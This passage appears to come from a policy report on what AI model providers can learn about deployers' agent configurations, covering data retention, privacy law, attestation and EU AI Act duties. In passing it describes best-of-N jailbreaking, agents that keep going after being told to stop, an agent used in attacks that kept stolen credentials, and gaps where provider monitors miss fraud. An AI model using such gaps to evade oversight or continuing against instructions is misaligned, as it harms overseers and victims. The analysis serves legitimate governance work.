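Reports from only some customers may also leave a provider unsure how many tasks run unchecked. Suppose customers who account for 80% of all payment tasks send reports, and 2% of their tasks, or 1.6% of the total, run unchecked. Anywhere from none to all of the other customers' tasks could also run unchecked, so the true share lies between 1.6% and 21.6%. A provider that can tolerate about 5%, as in the earlier example, still wouldn't know whether it was within its limit. Without assumptions about the customers who don't report, it could be sure only if the reports covered about 97%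 of tasks.

A provider would assume that customers that don't report resemble those that do to some degree, though companies with poor controls have more reason not to report, and some have no log to count. Checking a few reports against the underlying records would improve accuracy but involve some of the intrusion that summaries avoid.

### Signed statements of configuration

A self-declared list of tools adds little on a plain API, because the requests already contain the tool definitions that the model receives. A signed statement can also cover permissions and approval rules. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

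*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that a person sign a "mandate" that names the agent's credential, the services it may contact, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The agent then signs a short statement for each action. The statement contains a fingerprint of the mandate, a counter that always increases, and two marks: one for an action within the mandate, and one for an action that a person has specifically approved. For the payment of 6,800 euros, the second mark would come with the employee's own signature.

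These statements would supply the permission and approval fields in a form that an outsider could check, and a gap in the counter might reveal a missing record. But the agent presents them to the service it contacts, here the finance system, not to the model provider. The mandate may also permit less than the service account does, and if the finance system doesn't enforce the mandate, a thief with the account's password could ignore it. An employee's signature proves that someone approved the payment, but not that they compared the bank account with the supplier register.

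Evidence from a computer's hardware is harder to fake than a statement from the company. In remote attestation, a protected part of the computer measures the software running on it and signs the result. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) discusses extending this to an agent's tools. At the start of a session, the finance system would receive proof that the agent has only a particular set of tools and that nobody has tampered with them since their developers signed them.

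That would reveal a hidden email tool, but *Who Governs the Machine?* notes that the proof doesn't show that the tools suit the task or are free of flaws, and that combining individually harmless tools may be dangerous. Measuring the code of `create_payment` also wouldn't reveal whether it uses a test or live account, unless the measurement covered the credential.

A statement made at the start of a session can also go out of date before the session ends. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a design for monitoring agents on high-performance computers. By default, it produces a signed record of an agent's file access, data volumes and process state every second. These records track the agent's activity much more closely than a single statement does, but someone has to store and check far more evidence.

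Such evidence can be sensitive. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed identity standard, warns that attestation may expose details of a company's infrastructure. A list of which agents can make payments, and the amount above which a person checks them, could help a fraudster. The manufacturer might prefer to have an auditor inspect the configuration and sign a shorter statement, such as "no payment above 5,000 euros runs without approval". The provider would then depend on the auditor's competence and on how recent the inspection was.

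### Why better logs don't automatically inform the provider

A deployer chooses where to send its telemetry, usually its own monitoring system or a specialist company. For example, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, documents how customers can send it telemetry from Claude Code. Even if the manufacturer kept a complete, signed log of every payment, the model provider would still receive only the API requests. Some deployers are legally required to keep logs, but that requirement alone doesn't change where the data goes.

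Rao and colleagues looked at why so little information moves between companies. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants, including model developers, deployers, evaluators and federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring" and asked what companies should report up and down the chain, and when. According to one of the papers, developers don't know how others use their models unless a deployer monitors that use or passes on information from its customers. The report is better evidence that these problems exist than of their extent, because it doesn't measure how common each one is and its workshop quotations are anonymous and close to verbatim.

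**The deployer's incentives.** The manufacturer pays to prepare a report, while much of the benefit goes to the provider and its other customers. Sharing may also reveal trade secrets or an embarrassing weakness, and privacy law or confidentiality terms may forbid it. Participants in the NIST workshops said there was a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one said that customers won't pay for monitoring features they haven't asked for.

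Deployers might share more if they got something in return. A provider that knows which customers' agents make payments without approval could warn those customers first about a new kind of forged invoice. It could also limit certain capabilities to customers who report their controls, much as it already vets customers for cybersecurity work.

Better data on how agents are configured would let a provider use a smaller safety margin and give regulators evidence instead of assumptions. But asking for that data may drive customers to a competitor that asks for less. The provider may also prefer not to know. For example, if a signatory to the EU's Code of Practice learned that half of all payment agents had lost their approval step, it could have to update its risk report and might face liability.

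The finance system's operator has its own reasons to keep good logs, because it must investigate disputed payments and stop abuse. Chan and colleagues suggest that tool operators could also refuse agents that lack an identifier or certain guarantees. A bank or finance system could require a signed mandate before accepting payments from an agent, and the manufacturer would have to comply or do without the service. This might improve configurations faster than any report to the model provider. But the provider would learn of the new rule only if someone told it, and until then its risk assessment would rest on the old assumption.

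## Privacy and confidentiality limits on provider monitoring

A manufacturer's payment logs and the requests it sends to its model provider both contain information about people and companies that never agreed to deal with an AI developer. The manufacturer therefore can't simply forward the logs to help the provider, and the provider can't freely study the requests it already receives.

### What the payment agent's traffic contains

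Take one genuine invoice from a small engineering workshop. By the time the model outputs a call to `create_payment`, the provider's servers have processed:

- the workshop's bank account and the name of its owner, who trades under that name
- the name and email address of the employee who ordered the parts
- the unit price and discount that the two companies negotiated

Because the agent software resends the history each time, these details may pass through the provider's servers several times in one session.

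The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, including the workshop owner and the employee, but generally not the bank account of a large company. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists invoice processing as a common type of agent that falls under the GDPR because it involves employee and vendor data. OpenAI's standard data processing terms (2025) also list customers' employees and suppliers among the people whose data OpenAI may handle. Prices are rarely personal data, so companies protect them through contracts and trade secret law.

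### When a processor may use the data for its own safety work

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. When the manufacturer pays its suppliers, the manufacturer is the controller and the model provider is normally a processor. A processor that sets its own purposes for the data becomes a controller for that use and takes on a controller's duties.

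Two principles limit what either company may do. Purpose limitation means a company collects data for specified purposes and doesn't later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation means it uses no more data than the purpose requires.

Whether safety monitoring fits the processor's role depends on what the provider is looking for. If a thief runs agents with a customer's API key, detecting the theft helps the customer, and the GDPR already requires processors to keep data secure. Enforcing the provider's usage policy is harder to fit into that role, because the provider is then checking up on its own customer. Providers address this in their contracts. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) listed "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the purposes for which OpenAI processed data on the customer's behalf. The terms in force since January 2026 refer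 more generally to delivering the service under the customer's agreement, and they treat that agreement as part of the customer's instructions. Such a clause may not be enough to make the provider a processor, since under the GDPR that depends on who actually decides the purpose of the processing.

Studying configurations is the hardest case. A provider that wants to know what share of all payment tasks runs without approval is working on its own risk assessment, so it would probably be a controller and need its own legal basis. The most plausible basis is a legitimate interest that the rights of the people concerned don't override. The AI Act's duty to assess systemic risk strengthens that interest, but it doesn't explicitly require a provider to read invoices. The manufacturer would need a legal ground to share the data for this purpose, and somebody might have to inform the workshop's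 owner.

The GDPR is more lenient about reusing data for statistics if there are suitable safeguards. It doesn't apply to truly anonymous results, though it still covers producing them from personal data. A provider that only wants totals therefore has a better case than one that wants to keep the invoices.

Privacy commitments can also restrict a provider from comparing data across customers. Where California's privacy law applies, OpenAI promises not to combine one customer's personal data with data from other sources unless the law permits it or the customer asks for it. Searching many customers' invoices for one fraudster's bank account might need one of those exceptions.

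Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act doesn't adequately protect the "contextual integrity" of personal data when agents work across different settings. Contextual integrity means using information according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. For example, a workshop owner might give a manufacturer bank account details to get paid, not to help an AI company study its customers.

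### Trade secrets, professional secrecy and employees

EU law protects a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A manufacturer that sends its supplier's prices to a model provider for processing under a strict contract can meet that standard. Letting the provider's analysts read the prices is harder to justify, and the supplier's contract may forbid it. The manufacturer can agree to share its own secrets, but it can't waive the supplier's rights.

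Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers in 2026 and found that many face tight limits on who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. These customers saw the value of having a person review suspicious activity, but wanted that person to be one of their own staff. Companies also told Anthropic that they must notify all their own customers and update contracts when they add another trusted data vendor.

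Monitoring an agent can also mean monitoring employees. The log entry "Employee 417 approved at 14:32" is good evidence that a person was involved in a payment, but three months of such entries shows how fast employee 417 works and when they take breaks. In Germany, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The manufacturer could avoid most of this problem by sending the provider only the number of approvals. If one person approves everything, though, the total still describes that person's work.

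### Retention terms in late 2026

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the provider doesn't store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing, with stated exceptions. The provider's systems still process the text and can run automated checks on it. The table shows the main terms for business customers.

| Service | Default storage | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | Needs OpenAI's approval |
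| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic API, Claude Fable models | At least 30 days | Temporary option for eligible customers, or customer-held storage |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | At least 30 days, in the cloud company's systems | As above, with the cloud company running the checks on customer-held storage |
| Claude Fable on Microsoft Foundry | At least 30 days | Temporary option for eligible customers; customer-held storage to follow |

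Providers' limits on data retention have exceptions. Even with zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic keeps the results of the automated safety classifiers that label harmful requests, and it may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material for human review.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) for particular models and customers if it gives notice. Under "Private Retention", it stores content in encrypted logs that its staff are not allowed to read unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which is reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may store flagged content and have staff read it. A manufacturer with a ZDR agreement therefore has to check which models the agreement still covers.

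Many features that make agents easier to build need stored data, so they don't work under zero data retention (ZDR) or fall outside it. OpenAI's list of ineligible services includes stored conversations, hosted agents, uploaded files and batch processing. ZDR also turns off stored responses, so a chain of requests that depends on them no longer works. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, code execution is outside ZDR. So are the company's managed agents, and Anthropic keeps their session transcripts until the customer deletes them. A ZDR agreement with the model provider doesn't bind tool operators, so the operator of a remote MCP server follows its own retention policy.

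Hosted agents give the provider the clearest view of whole sessions, but a bank or hospital that insists on zero data retention (ZDR) can't use them with ZDR in place. The provider's best records will therefore tend to come from customers with less sensitive work, whose approval rules may be looser or just different. This skews what the provider can learn from stored data.

### How the terms changed during 2026

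On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its Mythos and Fable models, including for customers who had zero data retention for older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that checks on single requests can miss. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards.

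*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, health-care providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use of them. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible customers zero data retention until the system was ready. It entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

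The two designs are similar. The customer can keep prompts and outputs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, and an automated system scans them for patterns across requests. AWS staff could review traffic under the earlier arrangement on Bedrock, but neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read it with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share content with OpenAI, for instance to appeal. Anthropic's system instead sends a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, to the customer's security team to investigate. Relying on the customer to investigate works well when somebody has stolen the customer's credentials, but less well when the customer is the attacker.

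Both systems could miss the ten forged invoices. Anthropic describes a search for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, and OpenAI's examples include agents that continue after a user tells them to stop. Ten ordinary-looking payments to new bank accounts may match none of these patterns. The same systems could in principle count how many payment agents mention an approval step and report only the total, but customers would have to agree to this new purpose.

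### Clio and minimum group sizes

Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 as a way to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group.
3. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. A model also checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
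4. Analysts see the descriptions and totals.

Removing names from a summary isn't enough to hide a customer's identity. For example, anyone in the industry could identify the company described by "pays invoices for a maker of wind-turbine bearings in northern Denmark". If the system publishes a group only when it contains at least 20 customers, this manufacturer either disappears from the results or becomes part of a broader group such as "pays invoices for industrial companies". The minimum has to count customers, not just conversations, because one busy company could produce thousands of conversations.

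The same rule can hide the agents that a risk assessment most needs to include. In an invented example, 4,000 companies have a person check every payment and 12 let their agents pay any amount unchecked. The rates of harm are those from the earlier calculation, one task in a million with checks and one in a thousand without:

| Group | Payment tasks | Harmful payments | Published with a minimum of 20 customers? |
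|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 companies with checks | 10,000,000 | 10 | Yes |
| 12 companies without checks | 60,000 | 60 | No |

The published results would leave out 86% of the harm. The published examples in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy have the same blind spot.

Lowering the minimum group size would expose more customers. It is better to combine rare groups under a heading that describes their shared risk, such as "payments without individual approval", until they are large enough to publish. The provider could also report how many tasks fell into groups it dropped. It has to do this carefully, because a reader who knows that an industry has 21 companies and sees a published figure for 20 of them can work out the last one by subtraction.

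The system could also automatically warn each of the 12 companies that its agent seems to make payments without a check, so no analyst would have to learn which companies were warned. Some warnings would be wrong, since the check may take place where the provider can't see it, but each company could easily tell whether its own warning was wrong.

Agent platforms weaken the protection a minimum offers and can also make the minimum too strict. A company that uses 20 accounts could pass the minimum alone. A system that counts API keys may drop all 5,000 businesses on a platform that uses a single key.

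### Checking traffic without keeping the text

An automated check can examine each request as it arrives, add one to a counter if the request includes a payment tool, and discard the text. This is compatible with zero data retention (ZDR), but it only lets the provider answer questions it thought of in advance. If the provider later wants to know how many of those tools could also change suppliers' bank details, it has to start a new count. It also can't go back to the original requests to check whether the program classified them correctly.

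The provider could keep only metadata about each tool call, such as the customer's identifier, the time and the type of tool, without the inputs and results. These records would show that the manufacturer's agent made ten payment calls in one afternoon, but not that the payments all went to new accounts. To detect new accounts, the system could also store a fingerprint of each bank account number, calculated with a secret key. The same number always produces the same fingerprint, so the system can recognise a new account without storing its number.

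The key is essential because without it, anyone with the records could calculate the fingerprints of possible account numbers and look for matches. Even when a key is used, the GDPR would still treat a sole trader's fingerprint as personal data as long as the provider, or someone it could reasonably turn to, can link it to the person. Metadata can also reveal secrets by itself, for example if a company names a tool after a planned takeover.

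**Confidential computing.** Special hardware can run a program in a protected area whose memory the machine's operator can't read. If the manufacturer wanted to give the provider totals from its approval log, the process could be:

1. The manufacturer encrypts the log and sends it to the protected area.
2. Through remote attestation, the hardware proves which program is running there.
3. The manufacturer confirms that this program releases only totals, then sends it the key.
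4. The program decrypts the log, counts the approvals and returns the totals to the provider.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a way to run AI models with guarantees that include hardware isolation, attestation and limits on operator access. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that such techniques can improve both safety and privacy, which people often present as a trade-off.

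The protection isn't absolute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* lists past attacks on this kind of hardware, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* cautions that the guarantees depend on which kinds of attack the hardware and the whole system are designed to withstand. The program's output can also leak information. If the manufacturer approves a program that releases every supplier's name, the hardware won't stop it from doing so.

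Confidential computing also can't add facts that are missing from the data, such as the approval step on a plain API.

A deployer can also send the provider less data. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model with downloadable weights that finds and masks personal data in text. The manufacturer could use it to remove employees' names from invoices before sending them to the provider, but it would need another way to hide prices. If the manufacturer redesigned `create_payment` to pay only into the account on the supplier's record, the agent's model wouldn't need bank details.

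### The argument over provider surveillance

Supporters of monitoring point out that customers will never report some harms to the provider, because attackers don't report themselves and a company whose API key has been stolen may not know it. Pogorelec describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent took part in an operation against roughly 50 organisations, delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each victim might have noticed only its own break-in, but the model provider could see the common source. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic conceded in a risk report that data retention would be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting coordinated attacks.

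Critics can reply that broad monitoring creates a new danger. Nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index rely on models from three companies. If those companies stored everything that passes through their models, they would hold the prices, legal advice and customer records of thousands of businesses, many of which compete with one another. One break-in or dishonest employee could expose all of this data, and governments would know which companies to demand it from. The providers also sell finished agents, so some of the businesses they monitor compete with them. Internal rules against misuse help, but customers can't easily verify that a provider follows them.

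Heavy monitoring may also defeat its own purpose by driving customers to models with downloadable weights, whose developers may receive no data at all.

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the advisory firm Greyhound Research says the real disagreement is about how much raw content a provider needs besides its alerts, not about privacy versus monitoring. A system has to retain some information to detect behaviour over time, so the question becomes who holds that information. In Gogia's view, zero data retention (ZDR) moves the burden of investigation to the customer, and the difficult part is verifying that an alert was right.

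Providers have a much stronger reason to keep content for catching attackers than for learning about configurations. An attack leaves traces in the requests, and investigators may need the exact words to tell a criminal from a security researcher. A configuration detail such as the manufacturer's approval rule often doesn't appear in the requests, however long the provider stores them. For risk assessment, a few facts from the deployer would be more useful and far less intrusive than a large archive of invoices.

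### What deployers could share without content

A deployer can describe an agent's configuration without revealing what the agent read or whom it paid. These facts can still be sensitive, so the form matters:

| Information | What it could still reveal | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Confidential projects, through custom names | Standard categories, such as "creates payments" |
| Account permissions | Which accounts are worth stealing | Yes-or-no answers to a few questions |
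| Approval limit | The amount below which a fraudster should stay | A range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 euros |
| Share of payments approved | One employee's work, if only one person approves | Quarterly totals without employee numbers |
| Configuration changes | Plans for new systems | The month and type of change |

Most of these facts describe a company rather than a person, so the GDPR will often not apply to them, but confidentiality obligations still will. A provider could therefore promise in the contract to use the answers only for risk assessment, and not for sales or training models.

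Some deployers should already have much of this information. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the basic compliance task for a company that builds an agent is to fully inventory the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A deployer could send the provider the parts about actions and permissions and withhold the rest. If it didn't trust the provider with those parts, an auditor or industry association could collect them from many companies and give the provider only the totals.

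## What the EU AI Act and similar rules require of deployers

The EU AI Act doesn't require the manufacturer to describe its payment agent to the model provider, though the manufacturer could do so without sending any invoices. The Act requires model providers to inform system providers, system providers to inform deployers, and deployers to report problems to system providers. No rule requires anyone to pass those reports on to the model provider. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, not on which accounts it can use.

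### Why the payment agent probably isn't high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law requires an outside body to check. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services.

Paying invoices isn't among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Nannini and colleagues, who matched common types of agent to the laws that apply to them, classify an invoice agent as high-risk only if it judges creditworthiness. Suppose the manufacturer asks its agent to decide, from past payments, which customers may pay after 60 days, and some of those customers are sole traders. The agent might then become high-risk without gaining any new permission, because Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of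 individuals. Looking for forged invoices wouldn't make the agent high-risk, because the same entry excludes the detection of financial fraud.

As long as the agent only pays invoices, the Act requires little of the manufacturer. It has to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though since the 2026 amendments it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. If the agent starts emailing suppliers, they may have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system. The Act would otherwise allow the manufacturer to run the agent without human oversight and delete its logs every evening. Bookkeeping law would require it to keep the invoices, but not a record of which tools the agent had. Having so few obligations is normal. According to the European Commission, an estimate made when it was preparing the Act was that 85% of AI systems would have no obligations.

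Now suppose the developers adapt the agent to handle job applications. They replace the three payment tools with `read_application`, `lookup_vacancy` and `send_reply`, which invites applicants to an interview or rejects them. The model and most of the agent software stay the same. Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example, so the new agent is almost certainly high-risk.

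The Act regulates the agent that writes letters more heavily than the one that can lose 40,000 euros in an afternoon because its categories protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that loses its own money to a forger has suffered none of these harms, but an applicant whom the letter-writing agent unfairly rejects may have suffered discrimination.

### What the draft guidelines say about classification

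In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. For each use in Annex III, they give examples of systems that are high-risk, systems that aren't, and systems that qualify for an exemption, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The newsletter article *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published it by early December. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

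Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The law firm Arthur Cox adds in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and that under the draft, complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole. The manufacturer therefore probably couldn't avoid the high-risk category by having one agent read the applications, a second score them and a third send the replies.

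Under the draft, the agent remains high-risk even if a recruiter confirms every decision, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Human involvement matters only as evidence for an exemption, which covers systems that do a narrow procedural task, prepare for a later assessment or improve work that a person has already finished. An agent that forwards applications to the right department might qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

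The legal category therefore hardly reflects how an agent is configured. In the earlier example of the forged invoice, a reviewer who caught nine bad payments in ten cut the expected loss by 90%. Adding that reviewer changes the agent's autonomy setting but would normally not change its legal classification. A regulator who knows only that an agent is high-risk doesn't know which tools and accounts it can reach or who checks it.

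### What deployers receive

If the manufacturer buys its recruitment agent from a software company instead of building it, the software company is the system provider and the manufacturer is only the deployer.

The flow of information starts with Article 53, which has applied since August 2025. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must help them understand what the model can and can't do, and it has to cover:

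- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy
- how the model interacts with outside software or hardware
- the formats and maximum length of inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the training data

The seller gets this documentation, but the manufacturer has no right to it. Model providers may also protect their trade secrets, and most developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

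Article 13 then requires the seller to give the deployer written instructions for use. These must state the agent's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, the human oversight it needs, and how to collect and interpret its logs. The seller might write that the agent rejects too many applicants with foreign qualifications, and that a recruiter should confirm each of those rejections.

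At each step, the writer has to anticipate configurations it hasn't seen. The model provider doesn't know which recruitment systems will use its model, and the seller doesn't know whether the manufacturer's account in the personnel system can read only applications or also all employees' salaries.

### Article 26, duty by duty

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. The first is to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. This makes the instructions the Act's strongest means of controlling how an agent is configured. If they specify that the agent must use an account that can only read applications, a deployer that connects an administrator's account is breaking the law. A seller can also make its recommended approval setting a legal duty by putting it in the instructions. An instruction to "ensure appropriate access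 controls" achieves very little, because almost any set-up would satisfy it.

The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 requires the seller to build a system that these people can understand, override and stop. The Act sets no minimum for how closely they must check the system's decisions. A recruiter with two hours to confirm the agent's decisions on 600 applications has 12 seconds for each, and may lack the time to find a reason to overrule the agent, even with good training and full authority to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues go further and call the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to operate largely without people. That seems too pessimistic for the recruitment agent, since the manufacturer could hold every rejection until somebody has read the application. But the objection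 does apply to any agent that a company buys so that nobody has to read everything.

If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For instance, the manufacturer shouldn't give the agent a ten-year-old job description that asks for a certificate nobody issues any more.

As deployer, the manufacturer must monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, inform the seller. Suppose a recruiter notices that the agent rejects nearly everyone with a career gap, which would affect many mothers. If this gives the manufacturer reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, the manufacturer must suspend use and tell the seller or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. Serious incidents have their own reporting rules under Article 73.

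The duty to suspend covers risks from using the system in accordance with its instructions, which leaves a gap for misconfigured systems. If the danger comes from an account with more permissions than the instructions allow, the manufacturer's first duty is to fix the account. Unless a serious incident has occurred, it may see no need to tell anyone, and then the seller won't learn that customers make this mistake.

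A deployer that uses a high-risk AI system to make or support decisions about people must tell them so. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on those workers. A rejected applicant therefore has a right to know that an agent was involved, but the company that trained the agent's model has no such right.

### Six months of logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the seller's post-market monitoring and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. Article 19 requires the seller to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

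These articles define a log's purpose but list its required fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. A log that shows which applicant the agent rejected and when, but not who confirmed the rejection or which permissions the agent used, might be enough. Technical standards should eventually settle this. Nannini and colleagues list two drafts, one on logging for AI systems and one on logging, transparency and human oversight. But in October 2026, only a standard on quality management had been published and the rest were still in development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

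Six months is also a short period for finding patterns that develop slowly. If the manufacturer reviewed its agent every December and kept logs for only the six-month minimum, the reviewer could examine decisions since June but not those from the spring, when many school-leavers apply.

The words "under their control" matter even more for agents. The operator of the personnel system may hold the only record of which account changed an applicant's file, but these articles don't require it to keep that record because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the AI system. They also don't require a model provider that only supplies the model to keep records. It may delete its copy of the requests after 30 days, or store none under zero data retention, while the manufacturer must keep its own log for at least five months longer. If the manufacturer's log is incomplete, there may be no other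 record left to compare it with.

### Impact assessments

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A private manufacturer that uses an agent to screen job applicants therefore doesn't have to do the assessment that a public hospital using the same agent would.

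The hospital would have to describe how and how often it will use the agent, who could be harmed and how, how it will implement human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong. The oversight description is the closest the Act comes to making a deployer write down an autonomy setting. The hospital would then have to notify the national authority of the results, but it wouldn't have to send them to the seller or the model provider.

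The 2026 amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* made this duty lighter. Deployers can refer to parts of an assessment they have already done under data protection law, and the AI Office must develop a questionnaire, possibly as an automated tool. If the questionnaire included the same question about individual approvals for every deployer, authorities could compare and count the answers more easily than they can with free text.

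### What reaches the model provider

Article 72 complements the deployer's duty to report by requiring the seller to run a post-market monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers may supply this data, or the seller may get it from other sources. Under Article 26, deployers inform the seller "where relevant". Together, the two articles require the seller to look for information but don't require deployers to report regularly on their configuration.

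The table shows who has to inform whom about a high-risk agent:

| Article | From | To | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Model provider | System provider | The model's abilities, limits and integration |
| 25(4) | Suppliers of models, tools and services | System provider | What it needs to comply with the Act |
| 13 | System provider | Deployer | Instructions for use |
| 26(5) | Deployer | System provider, and the authority in case of risk | Relevant findings from monitoring |
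| 72 | Deployers and other sources | System provider | Performance in use |
| 27 | Some deployers | Authority | Results of the impact assessment |

In this table, the model provider sends information but never receives any. If the manufacturer reports the problem with career gaps to the seller, the seller may pass the report on to the provider because it wants a better model, or it may rewrite its own instructions to the model and tell nobody. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that arise from use, but it doesn't give them a right to information from the companies that use those models.

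When the manufacturer builds the agent itself, even less information leaves the company, because its personnel department is legally required to report only to the company's own developers.

Under the EU AI Act, a model provider gets the most information from deployers when it also sells the agent. A company that uses such an agent for recruitment has to report problems to the firm that trained the model, because that firm is also the system provider. Model providers already see whole sessions in these products, so the Act adds information where they were missing the least.

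Supervision follows a similar pattern. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has been solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect the provider's premises, demand access to the system and order the provider to retain data. But it supervises deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. The manufacturer answers to a national authority, while the AI Office supervises the developer of its model, so neither regulator routinely has all the relevant information. The amendments do require authorities to cooperate, and a national authority can ask the AI Office to examine a breach once it suspects one.

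### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without training or selling anything. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The company must then manage risks, write technical documentation and have the system's conformity assessed, which takes far more work than following the provider's instructions.

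The third trigger covers the switch from invoices to job applications, but the result depends on where the agent came from:

| The agent the manufacturer redirects | Probable provider of the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Its own payment agent | The manufacturer, which built it |
| A ready-made payment agent | The manufacturer, because it changed the purpose |
| A general agent platform that clearly excludes high-risk uses | The manufacturer, for the same reason |
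| A general agent platform whose maker advertises it for any office task | Possibly the platform's maker |

The last row follows from the draft guidelines' presumption that a broadly marketed system is also meant for high-risk uses unless its provider clearly excludes them. The platform would then already be high-risk when the manufacturer bought it, and using it for recruitment might change nothing. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as largely confirming that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden. But it warns that the presumption sets a high bar for providers, many of whom advertise their products for recruitment or legal research. The wording of the provider's marketing could therefore determine which company has to test the agent for discrimination.

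It is less clear when a new tool or account counts as a substantial modification. The Act's definition covers changes that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affect the system's compliance or purpose. If the seller's assessment assumed read-only access, connecting an account that can delete applications might qualify. Agents' behaviour can also change without anyone modifying them, for example as they build up memories of earlier tasks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. That is a strict reading, but it follows from the structure of the Act, because a company that doesn't know how its agent has changed can't tell whether the old assessment still applies. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

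When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider must cooperate by giving the help described earlier. The 2026 amendments spelled out that help and made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

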